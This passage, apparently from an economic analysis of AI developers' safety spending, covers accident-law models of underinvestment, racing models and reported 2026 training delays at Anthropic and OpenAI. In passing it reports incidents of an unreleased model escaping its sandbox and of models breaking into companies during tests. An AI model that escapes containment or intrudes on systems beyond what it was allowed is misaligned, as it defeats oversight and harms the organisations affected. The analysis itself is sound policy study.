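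The most important obstacle is the cost of computing. Technical staff account for only $1.5 billion of the hypothetical developer's $6 billion research and development budget. Suppose the firm adopted methods as strict as those for level C flight software, and its staff costs rose by 55%, as Hilderman's figures imply, but it needed no more compute. The extra work would cost $825 million, which is 35% of the new staff bill but only 12% of the new research and development budget.

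The price of chips can change safety's share of the budget even when the firm does the same safety work. If computing became half as expensive, the developer's research and development budget would fall to $4 billion and its safety spending would fall from $200 million to $170 million, so safety's share would rise from 3.3% to 4.3%.

### Does AI spend far less?

AI developers probably put a smaller share of their labour into safety than makers of critical flight software do. Hilderman's low estimate for level C, 36%, is about ten times Glass.ai's 3.4%. If the true staff share at the four laboratories were 10%, Hilderman's figure would still be more than three times as high. To reach 36%, about 4,000 of the laboratories' 11,000 employees would have to work full-time on safety or on checks that an ordinary software company would not make. That is possible if every engineer's reviews and tests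 count, but it would require far more uncounted safety work than the companies have so far shown in their objections to Glass.ai's figure.

The comparison with drug development also suggests that safety is a relatively small share of AI development budgets. The earlier estimate put safety at just under 5% of the hypothetical developer's research and development budget. Even if adding tests of usefulness tripled this to 15%, it would be well below the half or more that drug companies spend on trials. Part of the gap may come from the price of testing rather than its thoroughness, since a drug trial involves paying hospitals and following patients for months or years, whereas an AI developer can run thousands of tests on a model in a day.

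The available figures don't show whether AI developers spend a smaller share on safety than nuclear power or aviation as a whole, because nobody has a figure for a complete reactor or airliner that separates safety from ordinary engineering. Anthropic's 6% is small next to the 81–88% for level A software and large next to the 1.6% that a reactor's operator pays its regulator, but neither comparison is much help in estimating the share of total resources that an industry gives to safety.

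In dollars, AI developers may already spend more on safety than some of the projects people compare them with. Anthropic's safety compute alone probably costs nearly $500 million a year, on the rough estimate given earlier. Certifying one complex avionics system at level A costs more than $25 million and typically takes five years or more. An airliner contains many such systems, so Anthropic may not outspend the makers of a whole aircraft. Still, a small share of a frontier developer's budget can pay for more safety work than a very large share of an ordinary engineering project's budget.

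## Does a low cost remove the incentive to underinvest?

A low price encourages a firm to buy more safety, but it doesn't give the firm a reason to buy as much as would be best for everyone. In a simple model of accidents, a firm that bears a tenth of the harm leaves ten times the ideal level of risk, whether safety is cheap or expensive. The low price still helps because the actual and ideal levels of risk both fall, so underinvestment does less damage. It can also end underinvestment if one affordable payment removes the danger.

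### How much safety a firm buys

Economists who study accident law look for the level of care that minimises the total of its cost and the expected loss from accidents, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives the example of an accident that causes a loss of 100:

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Total |
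|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 |

Moderate care is best, because high care would cost another 3 but prevent only another 2 of expected losses. A firm that had to pay for all the harm would bear the totals in the last column, so it would also choose moderate care. A firm that paid for none of the harm would take no care, because precautions would only add to its costs. Even a firm that bore half the loss would take no care, because moderate care would cost it 3 and save it only 2.5.

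*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives two reasons why a firm might bear only part of the harm it causes: victims may not sue, and the firm may not have enough money to pay them. If victims sue half the time and the firm's assets cover a fifth of the harm, the firm bears 10% of the harm on average, not counting lost customers.

Suppose a firm can buy units of safety work, such as a few thousand hours of testing, at a price *c* each. With no safety work, the chance of an accident is *p*₀, and the accident would do harm *H*. Each unit removes roughly a fraction *k* of the remaining risk, so after *s* units the chance is *p*₀·exp(−*ks*), where exp(−*ks*) is e (about 2.72) to the power −*ks*. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) uses a more general curve, in which more care always lowers the risk, but by less with each addition.

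If the firm's internalised share is *f*, its safety bill plus its own part of the expected harm comes to

*cs* + *f*·*p*₀·*H*·exp(−*ks*).

To make this as small as possible, the firm keeps buying until the next unit would save it only as much as the unit costs:

*f*·*k*·*p*₀·*H*·exp(−*ks*) = *c*.

Solving for *s* gives the amount that the firm buys:

*s* = (1/*k*)·ln(*f*·*k*·*p*₀·*H*/*c*).

The best amount for society comes from the same formula with *f* = 1, because society bears all the harm. Subtracting the firm's amount from society's leaves a gap of

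(1/*k*)·ln(1/*f*).

The gap between how much safety work the firm buys and the ideal amount doesn't depend on the price, *c*. When *c* falls, both amounts rise by the same number of units. The ratio of the firm's remaining risk to the ideal remaining risk is 1/*f*, which doesn't depend on the price either.

These results hold only if the firm buys some safety. If the first unit would cost more than it saves the firm, the firm buys none. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, proves this for a broader class of accidents. When injurers must pay for whatever harm they cause, those with assets below some level take no care, and above that level care rises with assets.

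### A worked example

A hypothetical firm has a research and development budget of $10 billion. Without safety work, it has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $100 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion. Each unit of safety work costs $1 million and removes about 2% of the remaining risk (*k* = 0.02). The firm bears 10% of the harm. These numbers and the variations that follow are illustrative, not estimates for a real company.

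| | Firm's choice | Best for society |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | $35 million | $150 million |
| Share of budget | 0.35% | 1.5% |
| Remaining chance of accident | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Remaining expected harm | $500 million | $50 million |
| Safety spending plus expected harm | $535 million | $200 million |

The firm could easily afford the ideal amount but spends less than a quarter of it. The net loss to society is about $335 million, the difference between the two totals in the last row.

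Halving the risk costs about $35 million, however large the risk is at the time. The first halving removes $500 million of expected harm, of which the firm would bear $50 million, so the firm pays for it. A second would remove $250 million of expected harm but save the firm only $25 million, so the firm stops. Society would gain from the second, third and fourth halvings and from part of a fifth.

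If the firm's budget doubled to $20 billion, its safety share would fall to about 0.17% and the ideal share to 0.75%, but nothing else would change. The budget doesn't appear in either formula, because the firm compares the cost of each extra unit of safety work with what that unit saves. *Legal Theory* argues that courts should weigh precautions this way when deciding how much care to require. A larger budget could still have an indirect effect, because a bigger firm may have more to lose, which would raise *f*, or may build more dangerous systems, which would raise *H*.

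The internalised share matters much more. At 5% or less, the firm spends nothing on safety and the whole 1% risk remains. It spends $69 million at 20% and $115 million at 50%.

### What happens when the price halves

Suppose better tools cut the price of a unit to $500,000:

| | $1 million a unit | $500,000 a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Units the firm buys | 35 | 69 |
| Best number of units | 150 | 184 |
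| Gap in units | 115 | 115 |
| Firm's spending | $35 million | $35 million |
| Best spending | $150 million | $92 million |
| Risk the firm leaves | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Best remaining risk | 0.05% | 0.025% |
| Net loss to society | $335 million | $167 million |

The firm happens to spend the same amount as before, but it buys twice as much safety. Its risk is still ten times the ideal. The public is nevertheless much safer, and the net loss has halved. As long as the firm buys some safety, the loss is

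(*c*/*k*)·(1/*f* − 1 − ln(1/*f*)),

which is proportional to the price. If safety became almost free, the loss would almost disappear. People who find cheap safety reassuring are right about this, even though the firm's incentive is as distorted as before.

If the price of a unit fell from $1 million to $100,000, the firm would reduce the risk to 0.05%, which was the ideal level at the old price. But the ideal level at the new price would be 0.005%. A regulator who wanted to limit the risk to 0.05% would be satisfied, but the firm would still be underinvesting.

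The gap persists because a firm that bears 10% of the harm buys a precaution only if it prevents expected harm worth more than ten times its cost. The firm skips precautions that prevent between one and ten times their cost, though society would benefit from them. When prices halve, a precaution that prevented seven times its cost now prevents fourteen times, so the firm buys it. Another that prevented 0.8 times its cost now prevents 1.6 times, so society would benefit from it, but the firm still skips it. This reasoning doesn't depend on the exact shape of the curve.

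A price cut doesn't reduce the risk if the firm still buys no safety. If the firm bore only 1% of the harm, it would buy nothing at either price and the risk would stay at 1%. The net loss would rise from $800 million to $883 million, because the safety work society was missing would now cost less. But if the firm bore 4% of the harm, it would start buying safety once the price was halved. It would spend $12 million and cut the risk to about 0.6%.

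The constant gap in units depends on the exponential curve. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* assumes instead that accidents follow a power law, under which each doubling of safety-training data cuts them by the same percentage. In its formulas, the ratio of what the provider's customers choose to invest to what would be best for their industry does not depend on the cost of data. If each doubling of data halves accidents and a firm bears 10% of the harm, the firm buys about 32% of the ideal amount of data and leaves about 3.2 times the ideal risk, whatever the price. Halving the price raises both the firm's purchase and the ideal amount by 41%, so the gap in units grows, while the net loss falls by 29%.

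That paper's results are more favourable to the market, because competition leads the customers to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. However, it covers smaller errors, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, but not catastrophic risks.

### When one payment removes the danger

The argument from low costs is much stronger if safety is a single, all-or-nothing purchase. Suppose spending $150 million would remove the entire $1 billion of expected harm, but spending less would achieve nothing. A firm would pay if its share of the avoided harm exceeded $150 million, so a firm that bears just over 15% of the harm would buy as much safety as one that bears all of it.

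*Efficient liability law when parties* quotes a well-known legal test of the same form. A person who doesn't take a precaution is negligent if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*. Society should take the precaution if *B* < *PL*, but the firm takes it only if *B* < *f*·*PL*. If *B* is low enough to pass both tests, the difference between them doesn't change the firm's decision.

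| Internalised share | Expected harm left, gradual safety | Expected harm left, one payment of $150 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% | $500 million | $1 billion |
| 20% | $250 million | None |
| 50% | $100 million | None |

The price of a safety measure can determine whether a firm pays for it. Suppose the measure would eliminate an expected harm of $1 billion, of which the firm would bear 10%, or $100 million. The firm would pay $90 million for the measure but not $110 million. If the price were $10 million, the firm would pay even if it bore just over 1% of the harm. Anyone who expects a modest, known sum to make AI safe therefore has good reason to think developers will pay it, even if they would bear very little of the harm.

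A firm that bears only part of the harm will pay for safety work only if the cost is small compared with the total harm prevented, which can't be judged from the work's share of the budget. Suppose the work costs $50 million, or 0.5% of the firm's budget, and the firm bears 10% of the harm. If the work removes $1 billion of expected harm, the firm saves $100 million and pays. If it removes only $400 million, the firm saves $40 million and refuses, although society would gain eight times the cost.

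Requiring a single payment can also lead a firm to buy less safety when its stake is too small. With a 10% stake, the firm buys some safety if it can do so gradually, but none if it has to pay the whole $150 million at once. The same is true of Baker's hypothetical company, described earlier. Its first $40 million of safety spending would be worth $450 million to society, but the company bears only 8% of the harm. It would therefore save only $36 million, less than it would spend, and would refuse. If it could buy the same safety a dollar at a time, it would spend about $14 million and cut the risk from 100 in a million to 43 in a million.

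The potential underinvestment is also larger with a single payment than with gradual returns. *Investing in Cybersecurity* reports that, for two broad classes of gradual returns, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss from a security breach. *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) extends that model to losses suffered by others. Counting those losses raises the best amount of spending by at most 37% of their expected size. In the worked example, others bear $900 million of the expected harm, and counting it raises the best amount of spending by $115 million, or 13% of that harm. The limit doesn't apply to a single payment, because society should be willing to pay almost $1 billion to remove $1 billion of expected harm.

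The law can make gradual safety spending work more like a single payment. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes the care a court considers adequate owes nothing if an accident happens. Suppose the court requires the ideal $150 million of spending and the firm would lose only what it owes in damages. If those damages would cover 10% of the harm, the firm is better off spending $35 million and risking a lawsuit, for a total expected cost of $85 million. Once that share is a little over a third, meeting the standard in full is cheaper. Without the standard, a firm with that share would spend only about $100 million. This is why Shavell finds that injurers can take the ideal level of care under a negligence rule even if they couldn't pay for all the harm.

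### Which safety work resembles which case?

The returns to testing and monitoring diminish gradually. Testers attacking a new model tend to find its most obvious weaknesses in the first week and fewer weaknesses in later weeks. Anthropic could have people read 500 flagged transcripts a week instead of about 50, but if its software ranks them at all well, the extra 450 will contain fewer serious problems per transcript than the first 50. A developer can always stop this work a little earlier, and a firm that bears only a small part of the harm will do so.

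Other safeguards are closer to yes-or-no decisions. A developer either cuts a test environment off from the internet or leaves it connected, and either repairs a known flaw in its access controls or doesn't. Once someone has invented a misuse classifier, installing it is a similar decision. If the classifier adds only 1% to the cost of running a model and blocks most attempts to get help with biological weapons, even a developer with a small stake may decide it is worth having.

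None of these measures removes all the danger from AI, however. An isolated test environment, for instance, doesn't protect the public once the model is on sale. Shavell notes that some early writing on accident law assumed one party could prevent an accident with a single, fixed amount of care. By contrast, Lawrence Gordon, one of the economists behind the cybersecurity model, advised never assuming "anything like 100 percent security" in an interview with Smith Brain Trust (2022), a publication of the University of Maryland's business school.

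A developer is more likely to face a long list of separate fixes, each of which removes part of the risk. It can rank them by harm prevented per dollar and work down the list. The most effective fixes behave like the single payment, and the developer buys them even if it bears little of the harm. Further down, returns diminish much as they do on a smooth curve, and the developer stops too early. The disagreement about low costs is partly about how the risk is spread over this list. A low price solves most of the problem if a few cheap fixes remove 99% of the risk, but if they remove only half, much of the remaining risk is covered by the fixes developers have the least reason to buy.

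An exception is work that a developer would do anyway for commercial reasons, such as training a model to follow instructions. If customers will pay an extra $1.2 million for a unit of safety that costs $1 million, the firm earns $200,000 by providing it, so it has a reason to do so even if it would bear none of the losses from an accident.

### Research with a large first cost

Safety research often requires a large payment before it produces anything useful, and the returns then come gradually. Suppose the firm in the worked example had to spend $100 million on research before the first unit of safety did any good. Society would gain from this research at any cost up to $800 million. But the firm would pay no more than about $15 million, because its safety spending and its share of the expected harm total $85 million if it can buy safety and $100 million if it can't. So it doesn't fund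 the research, and the risk stays at 1%. It would fund the research only if it bore at least about 23% of the harm.

Lower running costs help less in this case. If a unit of safety cost nothing once the research was complete, a firm with a 10% share could save at most $100 million by doing the research, just enough to cover the research's cost. Research on how to make highly capable systems reliably pursue their developers' intentions may have this cost structure.

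The returns to care can also come in steps, as in Shavell's table. If the firm bears 20% of the loss, halving the cost of care has no effect, because moderate care would cost the firm 1.5 and save it only 1. If the firm bears half the loss, halving the cost moves it from no care to moderate care. But the lower cost also makes high care best for society, so the firm still takes too little care.

### When nobody knows how well safety works

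The firm in the worked example knows that each unit removes about 2% of the remaining risk. Real developers don't have a figure like this for catastrophes, and the results change a great deal with *k*. The table keeps the price at $1 million and the firm's share at 10%:

| Risk removed by each unit (*k*) | Firm's spending | Best spending | Net loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.5% | None | $322 million | $478 million |
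| About 1% | None | $230 million | $670 million |
| About 2% | $35 million | $150 million | $335 million |
| About 5% | $32 million | $78 million | $134 million |
| About 10% | $23 million | $46 million | $67 million |

When safety work is less effective, the firm's incentive to fund it weakens more than the social case for spending does. At an effectiveness of 1% per unit, society should spend $230 million, but the firm has no reason to spend anything. Highly effective work helps in the same way as a low price, because the firm gets more for its money and both the remaining risk and the net loss shrink.

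Uncertainty about how well safety work reduces risk can widen the gap between the best level of spending and what the firm spends. Suppose there is an even chance that each unit of work removes 2% of the remaining risk or only 0.5%, and nobody will find out which in time to adjust. The best level of spending rises from $150 million to $213 million, because more work is needed in case each unit removes only 0.5%. The firm's spending falls from $35 million to $13 million, because there is an even chance that most of the work wouldn't repay its cost to the firm.

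It is also hard to tell from a firm's accounts how much it is underinvesting. In the table, the firm spends almost the same amount whether each unit removes 2% or 5% of the risk. An outsider who saw it spend about $33 million, a third of 1% of its budget, couldn't tell whether it should be spending $78 million or $150 million.

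## Does competition make safety cost more than its budget shows?

Time may be the largest cost of safety work, but no safety budget includes it. The earlier example of a month's extra testing counted only lost sales, but a developer that waits may also lose its technical lead to a rival. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that investing in prevention was no longer enough, and that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that prevention could keep up. He also warned that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom".

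### What six weeks might cost

Suppose a developer is ahead of its rivals, and staying ahead is worth $50 billion in future profits. If each week of delay lowers its chance of staying ahead by one percentage point, each week costs $500 million in expected profits. A six-week delay for $150 million of safety work would then cost $3 billion, twenty times as much as the work itself. All these numbers are assumptions, but the delay would still cost twice as much as the work if the lead were worth only $5 billion.

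The loss depends on how long the rivals wait too. If the lead is worth *V*, each week of relative delay costs a fraction *q* of it, the firm waits *d* weeks and its rivals wait *r* weeks, the firm loses

*V*·*q*·(*d* − *r*).

| Rivals' delay | Cost of a six-week delay to the leader | Compared with a $150 million safety bill |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3 billion | 20 times |
| 2 weeks | $2 billion | 13 times |
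| 4 weeks | $1 billion | 7 times |
| 6 weeks | None | 0 |

Some costs remain even if every developer waits equally, because the new model still goes on sale six weeks late. The hypothetical developer from earlier expected its next model to bring in $300 million a month, so it would lose about $400 million if it never made up the sales. It would probably lose less, since its customers would have no newer product to switch to. Most of the cost therefore comes from waiting while competitors don't, which is the main economic argument for rules that bind all developers.

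When a firm loses its lead, most of the loss also falls on the firm rather than the public, because a competitor collects much of the $50 billion and the public mainly gets a better model later. The public loses more if that competitor is also more careless. In the single-firm example, $150 million of safety work prevented $950 million of expected harm. If that work also delayed the firm by six weeks, the total cost to the firm would be $3.15 billion, so it would refuse even if it had to pay for all the harm itself. Competition thus adds a second reason to underinvest in safety, besides the fact that other people bear most of the harm.

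Safety work adds this cost only when it causes a delay. Researchers who study last year's model while engineers train the next one don't delay anything. But developers can't run the final tests on a model until it exists, so those tests can delay its release even if they cost little.

Anthropic's finances offer a rough check on whether a delay could cost billions of dollars. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. If all that growth had depended on new models, and a six-week delay had pushed it back by six weeks, the quarter's revenue would have been about 16%, or $2.7 billion, lower. This is a high estimate, because existing models also win new customers.

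The same quarter suggests that falling behind is expensive but not ruinous. Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half, even though thezvi describes the quarter as a rough patch in which the company's models compared poorly with OpenAI's.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had moved pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay is at least six weeks and that Anthropic will extend it if safety has not improved enough by January. The company wants the time to improve alignment and make its models' weights harder to steal.

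Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. At our firm's rate of $750,000 a year per safety employee, 100 people cost $75 million a year. Anthropic already employed them, so its total wage bill need not rise, but it gives up the work they would have done on more capable models.

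The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Safety and security research is exempt. How much this rule slows research depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one, which staff can keep using. The wait sets the company back a little over one day if the new model would make research 10% faster, and almost five days if it would make research 50% faster.

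Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is nearly half of a typical lead over an American rival, and 12% to 23% of a six-to-twelve-month lead over a Chinese one. Scripps News reports that he also wrote of "costly delays" and that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes passages in which he says the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. None of these accounts includes a dollar figure from him.

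Outsiders can't easily check the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that only the company decides when its safeguards are good enough. But Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, and it listed losing ground to competitors among its risks. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

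The newsletter also notes that Anthropic released two updated models on 9 November, so the delay did little to reduce its current sales. The newsletter's claim that investors saw no cost in the delay is weaker. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but an index provider was adding the company to its indexes, which forced some funds to buy the shares. A $3 billion loss would also be only about 0.2% of Anthropic's market value of roughly $1.3 trillion, far too little to detect in a move that large.

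An earlier delay may have been a bigger sacrifice. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

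### OpenAI's pauses and the firms that kept going

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, while it strengthened its research environments and expanded monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company's largest planned frontier training run was still on hold. At the assumed $500 million a week, the two-week pause alone would cost $1 billion, five times the earlier estimate for a year of monitoring at our hypothetical firm.

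In September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Shelving a finished model is an especially visible sacrifice because the developer has already paid to train it and gives up the sales. But if the model was likely to cause another incident, releasing it could have cost OpenAI more than withholding it.

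Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. These gave customers new alternatives while Anthropic and OpenAI were holding models back. Google had also disclosed a safety problem in September, when it said that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test of its cyber abilities. The releases don't show that Google skipped any safety work, since it may have done the work in parallel or faster.

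According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that a Chinese rival's model, GLM-5.3, also nearly matched Mythos in one important skill, exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had a Mythos-class model, so the four months of restricted access used up about half of its lead over this rival in that skill.

### What the delays say about willingness to pay

These cases are good evidence that leading developers sometimes accept delays of weeks or months for safety, even when their rivals do not wait. We can't tell from them how much money the developers were willing to lose. If Anthropic's six-week delay really cost $3 billion, the company valued the extra safety at that much or more. But its managers may have expected to lose very little, because engineers could use the time to improve the training data or because existing models were selling well.

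Both delays followed safety incidents, so they can't show what either company would have done otherwise. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI's August pause followed an incident in which an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Anthropic announced its delay four months after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations. Amodei said that no single incident prompted the delay, but public pressure was strong by then, and a company gains more from visible caution when it is under scrutiny.

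Two decisions Anthropic made before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face are better evidence on that point. One was to restrict the release of Mythos. The other came in February 2025, when safety staff feared that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) recounts Bloomberg's report that Amodei postponed the launch for nearly a week of tests while closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He called the decision "painful". The tests found the model less dangerous than feared, so the case doesn't show whether Anthropic would have waited for months.

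Developers also have more reason to publicise the delays they accept than the tests they drop for lack of time, so a list of announced pauses makes the industry look more patient than it is. On thezvi's reading of Anthropic's own filing, the company would not slow down by itself beyond admitting outside evaluators, and it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to automate its own research. The November delay goes somewhat further than the filing did, but only for six weeks at first.

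The pressure to keep up may grow. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and notes that the leading laboratories will have to earn a profit on that investment. A precaution can also cost a company more than the expense of running it if it drives customers to a competitor. Amodei says rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it.

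### A race in which safety costs no money

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) explain in *Racing to the Precipice* how rivalry can lead developers to cut corners even if safety is free. Jensen and colleagues trace a growing literature on technology races back to that paper. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its system turns out safe. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, wins. Safety requires no spending in the model, but choosing more of it lowers a team's score.

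A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that one leads by an amount *L* in skill. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it only by choosing slightly less than *s* − *L*. That is worthwhile if *s* − *L* is greater than (1 − *e*)·*s*, the value of letting the leader win. The safest choice that still keeps the leader in front is therefore

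*s* = *L*/*e*,

or 1 if *L*/*e* is larger than 1. A leader with an advantage of 0.3 over a bitter rival (*e* = 1) can afford only a 30% chance of a safe outcome. If *e* is 0.5, it can afford 60%. The size of the lead limits how careful the leader can be, so a developer that has used up its lead on one delay has less room for the next.

Information matters too. Solving the two-team model, with skill spread evenly between 0 and 1, gives these average chances of a safe outcome:

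| What the teams know | Bitter rivals (*e* = 1) | Milder rivals (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 50% | 100% |
| Their own skill only | 33% | 44% |
| Both teams' skill | 33% | 58% |

Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that information tends to make the race more dangerous. Ignorance is the safest condition in both columns, because a team that doesn't know how close the race is has less reason to gamble on a small cut in safety. But when the rivalry is milder, the race is safer if both teams know who is ahead than if each knows only its own skill. Jensen and colleagues cite later work finding that publicly revealing capabilities reduces risk, except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Openness about progress could therefore reduce or increase risk, depending on how much developers dislike losing to each other.

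More competitors increase the danger. With five bitter rivals who know each other's skill, the average chance of a safe outcome falls from 33% to 17%, because the best team is usually only slightly ahead of the second best. The danger is smaller when skill matters more relative to safety. If skill ranges from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 1, two such rivals reach a safe outcome 77% of the time, because the leader is often too far ahead for the other to catch up by taking risks.

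The model assumes a single winner and a single finish, and this assumption exaggerates the pressure on today's developers. Anthropic grew strongly during a weak quarter, which shows that a developer can be behind and still earn a lot of money. The assumption is more plausible if, as Anthropic's filing suggests, the first developer to automate its own research could pull away from everyone else.

A more recent preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, examines when two competitors would pause. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in some conditions both prefer to pause but each fears that the other will keep going. In others, the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to overtake it. In the model, the laggard stops speeding up once it believes a catastrophe would be severe enough, but restricting its chip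 supply does not stop it. If that is right, evidence of danger that convinces a rival could do more than a larger lead to reduce what a developer loses by waiting.

### Does cheaper computing make a race safer?

Safety work and better models both need computing power, so a fall in its price makes both cheaper. Jensen and colleagues study what happens then. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which improves its odds of avoiding a disaster. Three numbers determine the result:

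- *α* is the percentage by which the odds of avoiding a disaster improve when a developer uses 1% more compute for safety.
- *β* is the percentage by which performance improves when it uses 1% more compute for performance.
- *θ* is the percentage by which those odds get worse when performance improves by 1%.

For identical developers, a higher price of compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if

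*θ* > *α*/*β*.

The reason is easiest to see if a developer doubles the compute it uses for each purpose. The extra safety compute multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by 2 to the power *α*, while the extra performance divides them by 2 to the power *θβ*. If *α* and *β* are both 0.5, the two effects cancel at *θ* = 1:

| *θ* | Effect of doubling all compute on the odds | Chance of avoiding a disaster, if it was 90% |
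|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Multiplies them by 1.19 | 91.5% |
| 1 | No change | 90% |
| 2 | Multiplies them by 0.71 | 86.4% |

If making a model more powerful also makes it much harder to control, cheaper computing encourages developers to build dangerous models faster than they make them safe. In the single-firm example, cheaper safety work never increased the risk. Here it can, because the developer also uses the cheaper computing to compete. The condition does not apply to a discovery that makes only safety work cheaper.

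Nobody knows which side of the line AI is on. Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does, and *θ* is harder still to measure because it concerns models that don't exist yet. Their model also leaves out developers that enter or quit the race. The model is more useful for identifying what to measure than for predicting the effect of next year's chip prices.

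The model supports the idea that a comfortable lead lets a developer invest more in safety. A large enough subsidy to one developer can bring the chance of a disaster as close to zero as desired, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can devote cheap compute to safety. A smaller subsidy may increase the danger by making the race closer or more intense. When performance and safety conflict strongly, helping the weaker developer catch up leads both to skimp on safety. Even subsidising the more safety-conscious developer often increases the danger, unless that developer is much more concerned about safety than its rivals.

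### When safety saves time

Safety work can also speed a developer up, because a laboratory that prevents an incident doesn't have to halt training, investigate the damage and rebuild its systems. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) uses the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". OpenAI's experience in 2026 fits the slogan fairly well, since stronger isolation before July might have prevented its August pause.

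Whether a precaution saves time depends on how likely and how long the interruption would be. If the precaution takes *t* weeks and lowers the chance of an *h*-week halt by *x*, it saves time on average when

*x*·*h* > *t*.

A precaution that takes one week saves time on average only if it lowers the chance of a two-week halt by more than 50 percentage points. For a product withdrawal that would cause a twelve-week delay, a reduction of just over 8 points is enough. This favours precautions against long interruptions, and measures that engineers can put in place without stopping other work.

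Caution can also attract staff. thezvi quotes Amodei as saying that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in the practice when candidates told them so. If better engineers make up for weeks lost to caution, the net delay is shorter. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying this, but if rivals did copy the practices, that would be evidence that they saw a benefit.

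A developer gains least from preventing an accident when the accident would interrupt its competitors too. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any frontier laboratory could hurt its own business by causing a public backlash and sweeping regulation. For example, if an accident at any of four laboratories would halt all four for six weeks, and a one-week precaution would lower one laboratory's chance of causing it by 10 percentage points, the precaution would save that laboratory an average of 0.6 weeks, less than the week it takes, but would save the four together 2.4 weeks. The precaution would also let the other three gain a week on that laboratory, while a shared halt would leave their relative positions unchanged.

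## Have firms in other industries skipped cheap precautions?

Boeing and BP both skipped precautions that would have cost far less than the disasters that followed. In both cases delay mattered as well as expense, as it does for AI developers. But two famous disasters are poor evidence of how companies usually behave, and statistical studies have more mixed results. American airlines had slightly more accidents after less profitable years, while American nuclear plants became no less safe, and perhaps safer, once their owners had to sell power at market prices.

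### The 737 MAX and simulator training

In December 2010 Airbus launched a version of its A320 airliner that promised to use up to 15% less fuel. Boeing had been planning an entirely new aircraft to replace its 737. In 2011, when American Airlines was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus after buying only from Boeing for more than a decade, Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead. This would cost about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new design, according to an industry analyst quoted in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation.

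The new engines made the 737 MAX less stable in some situations, so Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019 it acted on false readings, the crews of two airliners lost control, and 346 people died.

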